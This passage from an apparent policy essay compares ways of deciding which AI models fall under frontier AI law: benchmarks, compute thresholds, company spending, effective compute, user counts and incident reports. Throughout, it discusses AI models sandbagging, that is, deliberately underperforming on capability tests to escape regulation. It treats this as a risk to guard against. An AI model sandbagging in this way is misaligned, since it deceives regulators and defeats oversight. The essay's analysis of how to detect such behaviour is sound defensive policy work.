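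A capability trigger can use general benchmarks instead of tests of dangerous skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI by performance no more than a year behind the best across a broad range of them. This threshold rises automatically as models improve, and it reflects gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning that a compute count understates. It also gives developers less reason to sandbag. A model that did badly only on virology would still be covered because of its other scores, and developers would find it hard to sell one that did badly on everything.

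Neither general benchmarks nor a compute threshold would catch a small specialist model. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours, the tool found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents. To cover such a tool, a regulator would need a test of that particular skill or a separate rule for chemistry and biology models.

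Some companies would also prefer capability tests. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls them the best metric and asks for a capability-based approach as an "optional alternative" to compute thresholds. In the example, the law misses 2 dangerous models if the regulator can use either metric, but 28 if the developer can choose, because the developer will presumably pick whichever metric leaves its model outside the law. The submission also asks the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would increase the number of dangerous models below it.

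Ball and Ramakrishnan object to capability triggers for a different reason. If finding a dangerous capability brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on these companies for much of what it knows about the dangers of AI, so discouraging them from looking could do real harm.

Models might also respond to incentives. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which a perfectly rational agent sandbags. It builds on a mathematical problem in which an agent must stop making decisions once its total reward falls below a set limit. Real language models aren't perfectly rational, but the paper suggests that the share that sandbag may depend on the rule. Requiring both triggers gives a large model the most to gain from a low score. If that doubled the sandbagging rate among large models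 to 20%, the both-triggers rule would miss 36 dangerous models instead of 28.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mostly avoid the choice between compute and tests by regulating companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks counts. The figure is an illustration, and they say legislators could instead count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

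A model can't lower its developer's research budget by failing a test, so a trigger based on that budget resists sandbagging as well as a compute threshold does. It also covers small models made by large companies. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Google alone, so it would almost certainly be covered no matter how little compute it used to train each Claude model.

They give several other reasons to regulate the company:

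- The law wouldn't have to define a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update existing ones.
- It could cover dangers that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing a valuable training method.
- It could cover dozens of small models working together, which might be as dangerous as one large model.
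- Companies change more slowly than models, so legislators wouldn't have to update the trigger as often.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs, because a widely used model needs continuous monitoring. American law regulates drugs largely one product at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A financial product can suddenly become risky if the bank behind it fails, so the law regulates the bank as well.

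Companies might try to evade the rule by splitting their research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. California's AI law already counts affiliates' revenue toward a developer's $500 million revenue threshold, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

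*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns against generic company-level thresholds because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Anthropic and OpenAI may also look small by measures such as the number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could be covered just for experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would solve much of this, but it could still miss a company like DeepSeek if such a company can build equally capable models on a small budget. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo's (2025) comments on an earlier version of the report, also favours compute thresholds, combined with other measures, over company-level ones.

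Ball and Ramakrishnan concede much of this. They think company-based regulation would still be necessary, but might not be adequate, if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for those models beyond investing heavily in making society more resilient.

The example suggests that a spending threshold works better alongside a compute threshold than in place of it. Suppose companies above the spending threshold made 14 of the 20 small dangerous models and 75 of the 80 large ones. Spending alone would miss 11 dangerous models. A law that covered any model over either threshold would miss only 6, and the regulator could decide coverage without testing any models. It could then concentrate its testing on small models from low-spending companies.

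California's SB 53 instead imposes its heavier duties only when both compute and revenue are high. If the five large dangerous models from low-spending companies also came from companies with low revenue, those duties would miss 25 of the 100 dangerous models. That is a sizeable gap, though sparing start-ups may justify it.

Lawfare reports that the federal executive branch is now considering regulating companies through a self-regulatory organisation for AI, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The organisation would still need a trigger to determine which companies count as frontier developers.

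### Tests that can only add duties

A law could also let test scores add duties but never remove them. Training compute or company spending would trigger a basic set of duties. A high test score would add more, or cover a model that the other triggers had missed.

In the example, all eight large sandbagging models would still be subject to the basic duties, so for those duties the law would work like the either-trigger rule. The models would not be subject to any duties that a high score would have added. The basic duties therefore have to be strong enough to be useful without an accurate score. Protection against theft, access for outside testers and monitoring after release are good candidates.

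Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a limited version of this in a footnote. They say it might be reasonable to impose duties on any developer whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous capabilities, but they want legislators to be cautious while experts disagree about what counts as evidence. That caution is sensible when testers can't explain a high score, but less so when they have watched the model write a working cyberattack.

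The drawback is that the 60 large harmless models would always remain covered. Heim and Koessler support the EU's rebuttal procedure for this reason. But a law could exempt models based on other evidence. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model from some requirements if it has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of use, or if people have stopped using it. They also point out that an exemption can be temporary and can require a regulator's approval. This evidence isn't perfect either, because a model could behave well for months, but underperforming for every paying customer is much harder than underperforming in one round of tests.

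A regulator could also accept a model's low score if testers had full access and had trained the model on correct answers. A stricter rule that rejects even those scores makes sense for autonomous capabilities, where good answers to train on are scarce. For biology questions, it would probably burden developers of harmless models for little gain.

Tests that can only add duties also give developers even more reason not to test, since they have nothing to gain from the result. The law can require tests for large models, but for small ones it would have to reward testing without rewarding a low score. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that a developer could avoid some mandatory incident reporting if it tested its model sufficiently before release and published a summary. This would encourage testing, but regulators would lose some of the reports they would most need if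 the tests were wrong.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods. In its simplest form:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference year

Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 2023 levels of efficiency, which works rather like adjusting prices for inflation. If efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2025 is treated as having used nine times its actual compute. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, would count as about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP and exceed the threshold.

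Adjusting training compute by a yearly factor is better than lowering the threshold, because it doesn't change how older models are counted. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would still count as 10^24, while one trained with the same amount in 2026 would count as 2.7 × 10^25. A model also can't change its adjusted compute by underperforming, because everyone uses the same yearly factor.

But if the same factor applies to everyone, effective compute can't distinguish efficient developers from inefficient ones. DeepSeek's model scored higher than Grok 3, released the same year, but would still have less than a hundredth of its effective compute. Regulators would also have to agree on the factor. After three years, a threefold annual gain gives a factor of 27 and a tenfold gain gives 1,000, so the choice between these two plausible rates would move the threshold about 37-fold.

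A regulator could instead measure each model's performance and calculate how much compute it would have taken to reach that level in the reference year. This would account for DeepSeek's methods, but it would also make sandbagging possible again. A model whose true abilities correspond to 10^26 FLOP could underperform until it was rated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler note that effective compute is only as hard to game as the performance measure behind it. Training loss is harder to game than a benchmark because developers record it during training, so a model would have to learn to predict text badly, or appear to, throughout its own training. But loss is also a poorer guide to danger than a benchmark. Heim and Koessler recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now, partly because there is no agreed way to measure it. They think it is better suited to companies, which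 could use it to decide when to test a model during training.

The version with a common yearly factor still seems worth using as a guide when regulators review a threshold. They could use it to estimate how far the threshold has drifted, without making any model's coverage under the law depend on its score.

### Catching small models in use

Even a rule that covers any model exceeding either the compute threshold or the capability-test threshold misses small models that deliberately underperform on the tests. In practice, it also misses small models that nobody tests. Once people are using a model, regulators have evidence beyond its training compute and test results.

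The simplest trigger is the number of users. Heim and Koessler rate it "high" for both ease of measurement and difficulty of circumvention. The EU already presumes that a model has a high impact on its market if at least 10,000 registered businesses use it, which is one of the criteria the Commission considers when designating a model. More users mean more opportunities for accidents and misuse. But the number of users is a poor measure of the risk from a model that might cause harm on its own, or one that a criminal steals before release.

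Incident reports are more direct evidence of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms so that trivial reports don't overwhelm regulators. It also expects difficulties, since people often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even where the law requires it, and the federal cybersecurity agency's system for mandatory incident reports will cost an estimated several billion dollars over ten years. Developers of downloadable models may also never learn how people use them.

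Reports could help with many more dangerous models than the two small sandbagging ones in the example. If regulators test only a tenth of the small models, about 18 dangerous ones remain outside the law. If reports eventually exposed 40% of those, the number would fall to about 11. Reports would work equally well on honest models that nobody had tested and on models that had deliberately failed their tests.

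Incident reports may come only after some harm has occurred. As Heim and Koessler point out, a regulator can then stop the model but can't undo the damage. This may be tolerable for a failed hacking attempt or a minor fraud, where an early report can prevent something worse, but not for a pandemic. For biological weapons, regulators have to find dangerous small models before release, and incident reports are at best a backup.

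Reports can make later tests much better, though. If a customer reports that a small model wrote a working cyberattack, testers can give the model the same task with the same tools. If it succeeds, the regulator has the evidence it needs to cover the model. If it repeatedly fails at something it has already done for a customer, the testers have good reason to suspect sandbagging and ask for full access.
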